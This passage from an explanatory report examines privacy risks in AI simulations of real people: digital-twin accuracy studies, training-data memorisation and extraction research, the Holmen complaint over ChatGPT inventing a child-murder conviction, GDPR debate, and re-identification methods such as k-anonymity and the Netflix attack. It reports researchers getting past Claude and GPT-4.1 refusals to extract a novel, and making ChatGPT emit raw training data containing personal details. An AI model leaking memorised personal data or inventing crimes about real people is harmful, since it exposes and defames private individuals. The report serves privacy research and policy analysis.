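The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues liken to the correlation between height and intelligence. It was 0.145 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.08 for a generic prompt. On a separate measure of how close each twin's answer came to the person's on the response scale, the full twins scored 0.748 out of 1, the demographic twins 0.746 and the generic prompt 0.734. The difference between the full and demographic twins was not statistically significant.

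The two measures can diverge because twins' answers can put people in the right order without matching what those people actually said. In the researchers' example, one person rates their feeling of lacking control as 2 out of 7 and another as 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins show who feels less in control. That ranking may be enough for someone choosing whom to target.

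Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were closer to the generic model's answers than to their own targets' (insufficient individuation). They were closer still to the answers of demographic twins (stereotyping). The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views (representation bias). Their answers were more positive about both people and technology than their targets' answers (ideological bias), and showed more knowledge and better reasoning (hyper-rationality).

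The fourth distortion concerns privacy. The twins rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive, and hiring by algorithm as more acceptable, than the real people did. A company that used twins to find out whether its customers minded being profiled would probably underestimate their objections.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. The Columbia closeness score gives partial credit for near misses, so random answers score 0.629, which leaves little room for improvement. The Stanford survey score requires an exact match. The correlations aren't directly comparable either. The Stanford figures of 0.73 to 0.86 for personality compare the five traits within one person, while the Columbia figure compares different people on one outcome. On the Stanford measures closest to Columbia's, the interview simulations reached 0.56 for personality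 traits but only 0.11 for the economic games. Columbia's average of 0.20 falls between these two figures.

The larger difference is in what the researchers asked. The General Social Survey covers settled facts and opinions that people have often held for years, whereas many of the Columbia studies asked for reactions to something new. Peng and colleagues show that those reactions are hard to predict by any method. They trained a conventional statistical program on up to 650 participants' actual answers to each question and gave it the same 500 or so background answers as input, but its correlation stayed below 0.29 because the background answers didn't contain much information about the outcomes. A similar program in the Stanford study, trained on about 840 other participants' answers to each survey question, reached 72.6 percent, matching the best simulations without such training.

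The choice of model makes less difference. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of every kind of Stanford simulation by about four points, so simulations based on interviews kept nearly the same lead over those based on demographic facts (9.4 points before, 9.0 after). The Columbia team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got its best results, a correlation of 0.23, with GPT-4.1.

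The material given to the simulations also differed. A Stanford simulation given survey answers had answers to questions closely related to the one it was predicting, such as a participant's view of sex between young teenagers when the question was about sex before marriage. Simulations based on interviews did equally well without such closely related answers, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

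Other studies also found that a few facts about a person aren't enough. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated older Europeans' answers about retirement and money. Agents given seven demographic facts drifted towards the average answer. Agents given about 175 of a person's survey answers varied more like real people, but still avoided extreme answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) used personality questionnaires and found that many models stayed close to what people in general would answer, even when their average error was low.

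Four of the Stanford authors have a financial interest in Simile, and the team produced its revised analysis, including its reply to the Columbia findings, after the company was founded. Garzón and colleagues' study isn't fully independent either, since it shares two authors with the Stanford study, one of them a Simile founder. In the Stanford team's favour, they registered their main tests in advance, published their code and reported the failure on the economic games. They also addressed an objection from Peng and colleagues that nobody could judge the 2024 result without knowing how much the interview overlapped with the test questions. Scoring all 177 questions would have raised the interview simulations' accuracy from 69.4 to 72.4 percent. But outsiders can't obtain the interviews, so they can't fully repeat the analysis.

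The Stanford study is good evidence that a simulation built on rich data can reveal what a particular person already thinks or does, but the Columbia study is good evidence that such a simulation reveals little about how that person will react to something unfamiliar.

### What an operator can learn about a target

A simulation built only from demographics usually doesn't reveal anyone's private information, even when its answer is right. The privacy risk comes from adding a person's interview, survey history or messages. That risk is real even though the average gain in accuracy looks modest, because 15 more correct answers out of 150 may include one about an affair or a vote.

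An operator can also ask the model how likely each of the 150 answers is to be right, then keep the ones it is confident about and discard the rest. When the Stanford team had the model state these probabilities, they were well calibrated, meaning that answers rated 90 percent likely were right about 90 percent of the time. The demographic simulations were well calibrated too, but their probabilities barely differed from the overall split of answers in the sample. With an interview, the model could justifiably be confident about some answers and doubtful about others. An operator who asks only for an answer in the target's voice doesn't get these probabilities.

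Asking a simulation the same question twice does not show whether its answer is accurate, because it will repeat wrong answers as consistently as right ones. The interview simulations gave the same answer on a second run 96 percent of the time, while the participants repeated their own answers only 80 percent of the time. A simulation can therefore make a person's opinions seem more certain than they are.

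Language models can also make this kind of prediction for questions that nobody has studied. A conventional program first needs other people's answers to the same question. In the Stanford study, it needed answers from about 200 people to match the interview simulations, and the Columbia team found a similar number for the correlations. A simulation needs none, so an operator can ask about a local tax or a rumour at work as easily as about gun permits.

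The simulations also erred by making people more consistently liberal or conservative than they were. Across 92 political and social questions, the average correlation between participants' answers and their ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in those given the interview and survey answers. A simulation is therefore more likely to misstate the views of a conservative who favours stricter gun laws than those of most people, and an operator who knows that person's party may find the wrong answer especially easy to believe.

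## What models remember about people from their training data

The Stanford and Columbia studies simulated people using material the researchers supplied. When a persona prompt contains only a name, anything true and specific in the reply has to come from the model's training data. Language models retain some of that data word for word, including private individuals' addresses and phone numbers. But the researchers who recovered such details mostly did not choose whose details they got, so their results are weaker evidence than they may seem of what a stranger could learn by asking a model to speak as a particular person.

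### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training text, as opposed to general patterns. Some of it is necessary, since a model has to memorise how to spell words. To separate this from the harmful kind, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, started from extraction, which means getting a model to output memorised text. In their definition, a text *s* of length *N* is extractable from a model *f* if there is some prompt *c* after which *s* is the most likely continuation of that length:

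```
s = arg max f(s′ | c),   over all texts s′ of length N
```

Nobody can compare every possible continuation, so researchers let the model generate text in the usual way and check the output. Carlini and colleagues call a text *k*-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most *k* training documents. Memorisation is more worrying when *k* is low. A city's postcode may appear in thousands of documents, while a person's phone number may appear in one. Because *k* is a count of documents, a phone number repeated 50 times on a single web page still has a *k* of 1.

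Taken literally, the definition would make every sentence extractable, because a model will usually repeat a sentence on request. Carlini and colleagues avoided this by using only short prompts. Simulations call for the same caution, because a model can repeat supplied information without having memorised anything about the target.

Membership inference means predicting whether a particular text was in the training data. The attacker already has the text and learns only whether the developer used it. That can still be sensitive, for instance if a model was trained only on one clinic's patient records.

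It also matters whether the person extracting the text already has the original. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, in which the tester takes 100 tokens of known training text (a token is a short piece of text, often less than a word), enters the first 50, and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly. This is a good way to estimate how much a model has memorised, but anyone who has the first half of a private letter probably has the second half too. An outsider has to find a prompt that produces the letter, then recognise that the output is genuine. Some attacks require only part of the original. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that recovers personal details from a model but requires the attacker to have a copy of the training text with those details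 masked.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues showed that large language models can memorise some of their training text even when, on average, they predict unfamiliar text almost as well. Until about 2020, many researchers had assumed that large models memorised very little, because this average difference was small and developers trained the models on huge collections of text with duplicates removed. Carlini's team attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, because both the model and the pages were already public.

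In "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021), Carlini et al. had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages, some without a prompt and some from snippets of web text. They then looked for passages that were much more predictable to GPT-2 than to a baseline, such as a smaller version of the model or the file-compression program zlib. Repetitive text is predictable to both, but a passage that is predictable only to GPT-2 was probably in its training data. Ranking passages this way is a form of membership inference. The researchers selected 1,800 high-ranking passages, searched for them on the web, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of them. With the best combination of methods, 67 out of 100 candidates were memorised.

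Of the 604 passages, 46 named individuals outside national and international news, and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One gave a person's full name, address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in only one training document. Citing contextual integrity, Carlini and colleagues argue that reproducing such information can be harmful even when it is publicly available. The person whose fax number appeared had posted those details as the contact for a software project, but GPT-2 reproduced them in text unrelated to the project.

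The attack deliberately did not target specific people. It showed that GPT-2 held contact details for some private individuals, but it gave an attacker no way to request a chosen person's details.

Repetition, model size and the wording of the prompt all affected how much training text GPT-2 reproduced. One training document listed links to the website Reddit, some of them many times. Of the links the researchers report, the largest GPT-2 reproduced all that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. A medium-sized version reproduced about half as many, and the smallest reproduced none without extra help. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but produced 799 when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159". A failed attempt therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information, because a different prompt might have worked. A 2023 follow-up led by Carlini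 found that newer models also completed more of their training text when the model was larger, the text was repeated more often or the prompt was longer.

Commercial chatbots can reveal their training data even though their developers train them further to hold conversations and refuse some requests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers made ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, stop conversing and output raw training text. For $200 worth of queries, they obtained more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters, with personal details of dozens of people, though again they couldn't choose which people.

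### Extracting whole books

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a well-known book and repeatedly asked them to continue it. They counted only long passages nearly identical to the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent, without any attempt to get around the models' safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers found a way past the refusals, Claude produced 95.8 percent of the novel, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4 percent.

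A model can evidently store hundreds of pages. But Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Cooper and others had already found to be heavily memorised in Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven books in copyright extracted 10 percent of the text or less. Harry Potter exists in many copies and quotations, while far less is written about most people. The books that the researchers largely failed to extract are therefore the better comparison, though even those were published works.

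Newer chatbots have more safeguards, but the models underneath haven't necessarily memorised less. GPT-4.1 produced 4 percent of the book before refusing to continue, and it may have stored much more. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the problem in September 2025. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app, and on December 9 the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how much today's chatbots would output.

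Tests for exact wording also miss much of what matters for a simulation. BfDI (2025), Germany's federal data protection authority, warns that models can reproduce personal information in substance as well as verbatim. The simulated Orrell may reveal what he told the newspaper after the flood without using any of the article's words, and a test for exact wording would not detect this.

### Whether a name is enough

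A common worry is that asking a model to speak as a named person exposes personal data stored in the model. This can happen only if the person appears in the training text and the name prompts the model to recall that text. The reply must also contain true facts that weren't in the prompt, and the user must be able to tell that they are true.

Many people appear in the training text. *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025), a German law professor's submission to a BfDI consultation, lists authors, people mentioned in Wikipedia articles and users of online forums. It adds that Meta and xAI also train on social media posts, some of them by minors or about third parties. But a model often memorises nothing from a single appearance. The Swiss law firm VISCHER argues that a model contains only the few personal facts that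 occurred frequently in training. GPT-2's links fit that view, as do most of its single-document cases. Each random string that Carlini and colleagues recovered from a single document occurred at least ten times in that document.

Whether a name is enough for a model to recall facts about someone depends on how strongly the training text ties that name to one person. Pesch writes that users can extract training data from chatbots with a simple "Who is…" question, which is clearly true for well-known people. For others, the pi experiment suggests that adding a town or an employer could help a great deal. But an operator who adds such details has to exclude them when judging what the model revealed.

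Correct details don't prove recall either. A first name suggests a sex and often an age and a nationality, from which a model can compose a plausible life and get some of it right. Hamburg's data protection authority points out in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024) that output can match training data by coincidence. As with transcripts, substituting a similar name is a useful check. If the simulated person still has two children and a job in insurance, those details probably didn't come from text about the target.

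The last condition is the biggest problem for the argument. Carlini and colleagues could confirm their finds by searching the web, but a stranger who can confirm a fact that way could usually have found it without the model. If the stranger can't confirm it, they can't easily tell whether the model made it up.

How the four conditions combine depends on who the target is:

| Target | In the training text? | Does the name lead there? | True facts beyond the prompt? | Can a stranger tell? |
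|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity | Yes, very often | Yes | Many | Usually, from public sources |
| A dentist known in one town | Probably, on a few pages | Sometimes, if the prompt includes the town | Perhaps a few, among guesses | Partly, by searching the web |
| A private person with a common name | Perhaps once or twice | Rarely, because the name fits many people | Few, and mostly by chance | Hardly ever |

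The claim holds best for the celebrity, whom it harms least, because a simulated Taylor Swift mostly repeats what newspapers have printed.

The dentist is harder to assess because there is little direct evidence on people like her. *Who Gets Named* (2026) recorded how often models with web search named individuals in their replies. A name came up in 57 combinations of a person and a prompt, and for the median combination, a single run of the prompt produced that person's name only 5 percent of the time. The models therefore named these people inconsistently, even with web search. This is only indirect evidence about the dentist, because the study tested whether requests produced names, whereas someone simulating her starts with her name and wants facts.

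For a private person with a common name, the more likely harm is being confused with someone else. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had written a news story about the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the murderer. In another passage, it reproduced a pornography producer's real Instagram biography, then described an American fashion model as a pornography actress. Both passages combined memorised pieces that had never appeared together in a training document.

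This reassuring pattern for private people has exceptions. A user who knows the target, such as a former husband or an employer, can recognise a true detail that a stranger would have to doubt. GPT-2 also reproduced pages that had since disappeared from the web, so a model can retain information that a search no longer finds. Pesch worries that this undermines the right to be forgotten, under which people can have old information deleted or removed from search results.

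Fine-tuning on a person's own data creates a larger exception. If an operator trains a model on interviews, as Park and colleagues did with one of their models, the participants are in the training data by design, and the training links prompts about them to what they said. HmbBfDI acknowledges that fine-tuned models can sometimes reproduce their training data. Pesch argues that assessments of such a model should focus on what went into the fine-tuning.

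None of these experiments told a model to speak as the person whose details it held, so they can't show whether a persona prompt reveals more than a direct question. It might reveal more if a model that declines to list facts about someone mentions them while playing that person. It might also reveal less, because an instruction to play a part encourages the model to make things up. The pi experiment shows that a small change in framing can have a large effect, but not whether a first-person framing would make the model reveal more or less.

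### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed for him, ChatGPT claimed that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that a court had convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

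None of this had happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons. The complaint describes the age gap in the story as "eerily similar" to the real one. This made the story more alarming, because anyone who knew the family would have recognised these details and might have believed the rest.

The complaint doesn't trace the correct details about Holmen to any training text, so ChatGPT may not have memorised them. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model could have guessed it from a Norwegian name. Three sons are harder to guess, though ChatGPT may have included a third only so that the story had a survivor. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a case where the source of the false claim is clearer. ChatGPT described a journalist as a criminal after confusing him with the defendants he had written about as a court reporter.

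Holmen asked ChatGPT to describe him, so it gave its made-up account in the third person. If someone had asked it to speak as Holmen, the same account would have read as a confession.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated the accuracy principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, by failing to keep personal data accurate. It seeks an order from Norway's data protection authority for OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, a restriction on processing Holmen's data in the meantime, and consideration of a fine. Holmen had earlier complained to OpenAI himself and received a standard reply.

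ChatGPT no longer produces the story, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's use of web search. A search gives the model current text about a name, so it is less likely to make up details. The change doesn't show what the model would produce without a search, and the original conversation still existed when noyb filed the complaint.

In its complaint, noyb argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over the model. But by June 30, 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. In late 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

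### Whether a model contains personal data

Nobody seriously disputes that a chatbot's reply about Holmen is personal data, but European authorities and lawyers have disagreed about whether the model itself contains personal data when it is only stored on a server. If it does, people may have rights to access, correct or erase what the model holds about them. Otherwise, they can make demands only about the training data and the finished system's inputs and outputs.

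In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that language models store no personal data. It said that a model breaks text into tokens and never stores a name as such. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model keeps only numbers representing how such pieces relate to each other across the whole training text. It also argued that the EU's Court of Justice treats a number as personal data when it points to a particular person, as a vehicle identification number can, and that a fragment like "ller" doesn't point to anyone.

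The technical argument would also imply that an ordinary letter stored on a computer contains no personal data, which nobody would accept, since the computer stores the letter as numbers that stand for single characters. Stored numbers should count as personal data if together they allow someone to recover information about a person, as GPT-2's did. HmbBfDI anticipated a similar comparison with encrypted text and replied that no key can restore a model's complete training data. But a person whose address the model reveals has little reason to care that most of the other data can't be recovered.

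HmbBfDI's argument about effort is stronger. Under the GDPR, data is personal only if someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person it relates to. The authority held that extraction attacks require expertise, money and access to the original training data to check the results, and may break German law. Pesch replies that researchers have extracted training data from every relevant general-purpose model and keep improving their methods, and that ordinary users can do it with a simple question. She thinks at least some people are likely to be identified, so she treats these models as personal data. But she accepts that a model could count as anonymous even if some data can be extracted, as long as identification isn't reasonably likely. Both sides therefore apply the same legal standard and disagree mainly about how easy extraction is, which may vary from model to model.

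The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, took up the question in December 2024. Its Opinion 28/2024 leaves the decision to those authorities, case by case. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data through queries. It rejects a blanket exemption, and Varytimidou quotes it as stating that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous".

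Hamburg has since moved away from its position. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority explicitly gave it up at a 2025 court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, says only that the EDPB's opinion has replaced the Hamburg theses. The authority still focuses on the system around the model and argues that operators must limit the risk of extraction in any case. It also doubts that a company using a large language model can show that the training was lawful, because the training data usually comes from the open internet and nobody can document all of it.

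Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court went further in a copyright case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, holding that memorised works inside a model can themselves be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Copyright and data protection law apply different tests, but the ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model contains only abstract patterns.

Even a right to correct the model might not help Holmen much. When noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online. HmbBfDI itself tells users of Facebook and Instagram that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that developers currently can't remove its influence. Pesch considers removal expensive but usually possible. She warns, however, that removing some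 people's data can make other people's easier to extract, and that filtering the output may sometimes serve the person better. An invented murder is even harder to deal with, because the training data may contain no record of it to remove.

Whether a model legally contains personal data may soon depend more on who is using it. In July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which would replace advice from 2014. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft follows a recent Court of Justice ruling in treating identifiability as relative. The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A language model could therefore contain personal data for its developer, who has the training text and can search for matches,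 but not for a shop that uses the same model to answer questions about deliveries. A public consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026, according to Persónuvernd, Iceland's data protection authority.

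## How a few facts single out one person

When an interview transcript, survey record or persona prompt has no name, whether anyone can realistically identify the person behind it depends largely on how many other people match the remaining facts. Often nobody else matches all of them, even when each fact is ordinary. Researchers have shown this with hospital records, search queries, film ratings and phone data, though critics have long disputed how much danger these demonstrations revealed.

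### Quasi-identifiers and k-anonymity

A quasi-identifier is a fact or combination of facts that names nobody but narrows the candidates to one person or a few. Sweeney (2000) studied birth date, sex and five-digit postcode in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, because many American states were giving or selling hospital records with such details to researchers and companies. A combination can be rare even if its parts are common. In Hampshire, Illinois, the 1990 census counted only two black women, so a record with that race, sex and postcode but no name could belong to only two people.

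A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k−1 others. To achieve this, the holder makes facts vaguer or deletes records. These five rows come from an example of Sweeney's, with the birth dates shortened to years:

| Race | Birth year | Sex | Postcode | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | F | 02138 | Hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | F | 02138 | Hypertension |
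| Black | 1964 | F | 02138 | Obesity |
| Black | 1964 | F | 02138 | Chest pain |
| White | 1965 | F | 02139 | Hypertension |

All five women are unique when the table lists full birth dates. When it lists only the year, each black woman has the same quasi-identifiers as one other, so those four rows are 2-anonymous. The white woman is still unique. For the whole table to be 2-anonymous, the data holder would have to delete her record or make more columns less precise.

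The top two rows show a weakness of k-anonymity. A neighbour who knows that a black woman born in 1965 is in the table learns that she has hypertension, even without working out which row is hers.

### Counting in bits

Finding one person among about 340 million Americans takes about 28 bits of information, because each bit halves the number of candidates and 2²⁸ is about 268 million. A fact true of a share *p* of the population gives −log₂ *p* bits. Being male gives about one bit, and a trait found in one person in a thousand gives about ten.

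Suppose a transcript contains four facts about Dennis Orrell, the invented bus driver. The shares in this table are invented too:

| Fact | Share it fits | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a particular county of 20,000 people | 1 in 17,000 | 14.1 | 20,000 |
| Drives a school bus | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 20 |
| Is a man | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Has had the job for at least nineteen years | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1 |

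Adding up bits like this assumes that the facts are independent. If they overlap, a new fact contributes less. Orrell has been in the job for nineteen years, so we already know he isn't 25, and learning his age would rule out fewer people than if we didn't know how long he had held the job.

Reaching 28 bits also doesn't guarantee a unique match. On average, about one other person would fit by chance, and the probability that nobody else fits is only about 37 percent. A further detail that fits one person in eight adds three bits and raises that probability to 88 percent.

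### How many Americans are unique

Sweeney's best-known result is that birth date, sex and postcode probably made 87 percent of Americans unique in 1990. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. The 248 million people in her data lived in 29,343 postcodes, about 8,500 in each. Taking a lifetime as 76 years, she counted 365 × 76 × 2 = 55,480 combinations of birth date and sex. If people were spread evenly:

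```
8,500 people ÷ 55,480 combinations ≈ 0.15 other people per combination

chance that nobody else has yours ≈ e^(−0.15) ≈ 86%
```

*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) found a lower figure, 63 percent for 2000 and 61 percent for 1990. Golle used census counts of people by age and sex in each postcode and assumed that birthdays are spread evenly across the year. The typical American under 50 belonged to a group of about 200 people with the same postcode, sex and birth year. The chance that none of the other 199 has the same birthday is (364/365)¹⁹⁹, or 58 percent.

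Golle couldn't explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's analysis, but he suspected that the 1990 census data on ages in each postcode were too coarse. Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of the gap. She treated everyone in an age group as likely to be unique if the group had no more members than there were combinations of birth date and sex. Her rule counted all 37,077 residents of one New York postcode as likely to be unique, but if they were spread evenly over the 55,480 possible combinations, only about half would be. The rough calculation above also overestimates uniqueness, because it assumes that everyone lives in a postcode of average size when most people live in larger ones. Its agreement with Sweeney's 87 percent is therefore partly luck, and Golle's figure is safer to use.

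Less precise facts single out far fewer people. Golle found that 4.2 percent of people were unique when their birth date was given as month and year instead of in full, and 0.2 percent when only the year was given.

### Hospital records and search queries

Sweeney had already shown that an outsider could use such facts to find a person's medical record. In the 1990s, the Group Insurance Commission in Massachusetts released a database of insurance claims covering 135,000 patients. Sweeney paid $20 for Cambridge's voter list, which gave each voter's name, address, birth date, sex and postcode. She matched the last three against the database and found the hospital record of William Weld, the state's governor.

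In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from around 650,000 users, with each user's identity replaced by a pseudonym. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) recounts that journalists identified one user from the content of her queries. The pseudonyms linked each person's searches, and people search for places, relatives and illnesses. The identifying facts were in the text of the queries rather than in a column, such as birth date, that AOL could have removed.

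### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to predict such ratings. It had removed the names and included only about an eighth of its subscribers. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber's viewing, perhaps from a chat at the office, to find that person's record.

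Their method gives every record a score for how well it fits what the attacker knows. In simplified form:

```
score(record) = sum, over the films the attacker knows about, of
                weight(film) × match(film)

weight(film)  = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film)
```

A film matches if its rating and date in a record are close to what the attacker believes. A film rated by 100 subscribers counts 2.5 times as much as one rated by 100,000, because rare facts reveal more. The attacker accepts the highest-scoring record only if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. This guards against picking a similar record when the right one isn't in the published data.

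An attacker who knew eight films could single out 99 percent of records, even with two of the films completely wrong and the dates off by up to 14 days. For 68 percent of records, two films were enough if the dates were right to within three days. Without any dates, an attacker with six correct films out of eight could still single out 84 percent, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated.

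For those tests, Narayanan and Shmatikov drew the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix data itself. They also tried the method with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and found two strong matches. The best-matching Netflix record led the runner-up by 28 standard deviations in one case and 15 in the other, while the lead was no more than two for nearly all the other users. They could not confirm the two identifications and presented them only as a proof of concept. From one of the matched Netflix records, they guessed the subscriber's politics and religious views, which his public ratings did not reveal.

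k-anonymity is of little use for such data, because the holder has to decide in advance which facts an outsider might know. With film ratings, that could be any of them. Most subscribers also had no close counterpart in the data, so grouping them would mean destroying most of the detail.

### Mobile phone traces

Records of where and when people use their phones are just as distinctive. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study by de Montjoye and colleagues in which four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95 percent of people in mobile phone data. The share varies with the place and the size of the dataset. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found a share of nearly 75 percent in Shenzhen, China. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*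 modelled 20 million traces under a wide range of assumptions, and four points singled out at least 43 percent in every version.

Linking the traces to names has proved harder. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey, describes an attempt to work out drivers' home addresses from two months of location data and look up their names in a telephone directory. The attempt correctly identified 9 of 172 drivers. In a separate comparison of seven attack algorithms, the best re-identified about 20 percent of users.

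### Whether a unique match is the right person

Critics of the classical attacks argue that a unique record doesn't identify anyone by itself. The attacker also needs a source that lists the same facts next to a name, and some assurance that the match is correct. Barth-Jones made this kind of argument in a 2012 re-examination of the Weld attack. The Cambridge list contained only registered voters, so it couldn't rule out an unregistered man with the same birth date and postcode.

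*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives an example of a data holder using this argument. A health insurer publishes records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record that fits a male employee with breast cancer, and it includes details of failed treatment. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of its other 99,000 customers.

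Rocher and colleagues answer that the probability of a correct match can be calculated. Their model learns from a sample how common each trait is and which traits go together, then estimates the probability *p* that a random person has a given combination. In a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For Weld, this was 58 percent. A match can also be right by luck when two or three people fit, so the chance that Sweeney had found the right record was higher, at 77 percent. If the records had also included his number of children, five, it would have been 99.8 percent.

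The original match was less certain than its many retellings imply, but one more ordinary fact would have settled it. The model estimates that 15 demographic facts would make 99.98 percent of people in Massachusetts unique, so the insurer's defence is weak for detailed records. In tests with 1 percent samples, about 7 percent of the records that the model rated as at least 95 percent likely to be unique were not unique.

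The calculation assumes that the attacker's facts and the released facts are accurate and from the same period. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) point out that a mistyped birth date or an old address can make the wrong person look like a perfect match. They therefore count an attack as successful only if someone has verified the identity.

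### How often attacks succeed

Weld was also an unusual target. Facts about a governor are easy to find, and El Emam and colleagues note that if a famous person doesn't deny a medical detail, people may take that as confirmation. A later test by Sweeney's team addresses this objection well. The team examined the profiles of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of genetic and health data. According to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013), 579 had given their birth date, sex and postcode, and the team matched 241 of them to names using voter lists and other public records.

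An attack's precision is the share of its identifications that are correct, and its recall is the share of all targets that it identifies correctly. When nicknames counted as correct, 97 percent of the names matched the project's own records. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, from Sweeney's lab, gives a precision range of 84 to 97 percent. Recall among the 579 targets was therefore between 35 and 40 percent. These were ordinary people, but their profiles contained full birth dates, which a careful data holder would have removed.

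The critics' main evidence concerns properly protected data. El Emam and colleagues searched about 1,500 articles and found 14 actual attacks. On average, these re-identified about a quarter of the records, but only two targeted data prepared to an accepted standard. Only one of those two involved health data, and it succeeded for 0.013 percent of records, about one in 7,700. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four authors did consulting work on de-identification. Despite these ties, they had concluded in the review that the evidence was too thin to show whether the standards work.

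The number of published attacks is a poor guide to the risk, because researchers seldom report failed attacks and criminals keep their successful ones secret. But Golle's arithmetic independently supports the low figure. One standard under HIPAA, the health records law, allows records to include the year of birth but not the full date, and the first three digits of a postcode only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Even in the smallest such area, an average of about 130 people share each combination of sex and birth year.

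A recent test by d'Entremont, El Emam and colleagues also found a low re-identification rate. European rules require Google to share search data with its competitors. Measures to protect users remove identifiers, exact times and queries with rare terms, and keep no more than three related queries together, whereas AOL kept all of each user's queries together. The researchers used conference programmes and other public sources to build profiles of 98,501 named people, then looked for their searches. Google checked the suspected matches and confirmed about 93 people, or 0.094 percent of those profiled.

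That was below the 0.47 percent limit the researchers had set in advance. But each confirmed match took an average of three hours' work and cost €105, which they say would not deter an attacker. The measures also protect only the people who type the queries, so someone's name can remain in a query that another person typed.

Both sides can be right, because detailed records make most people unique and removing enough detail protects most of them. The difficulty for simulations is that their accuracy comes from that detail, as the Stanford study found.

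### From small tests to large populations

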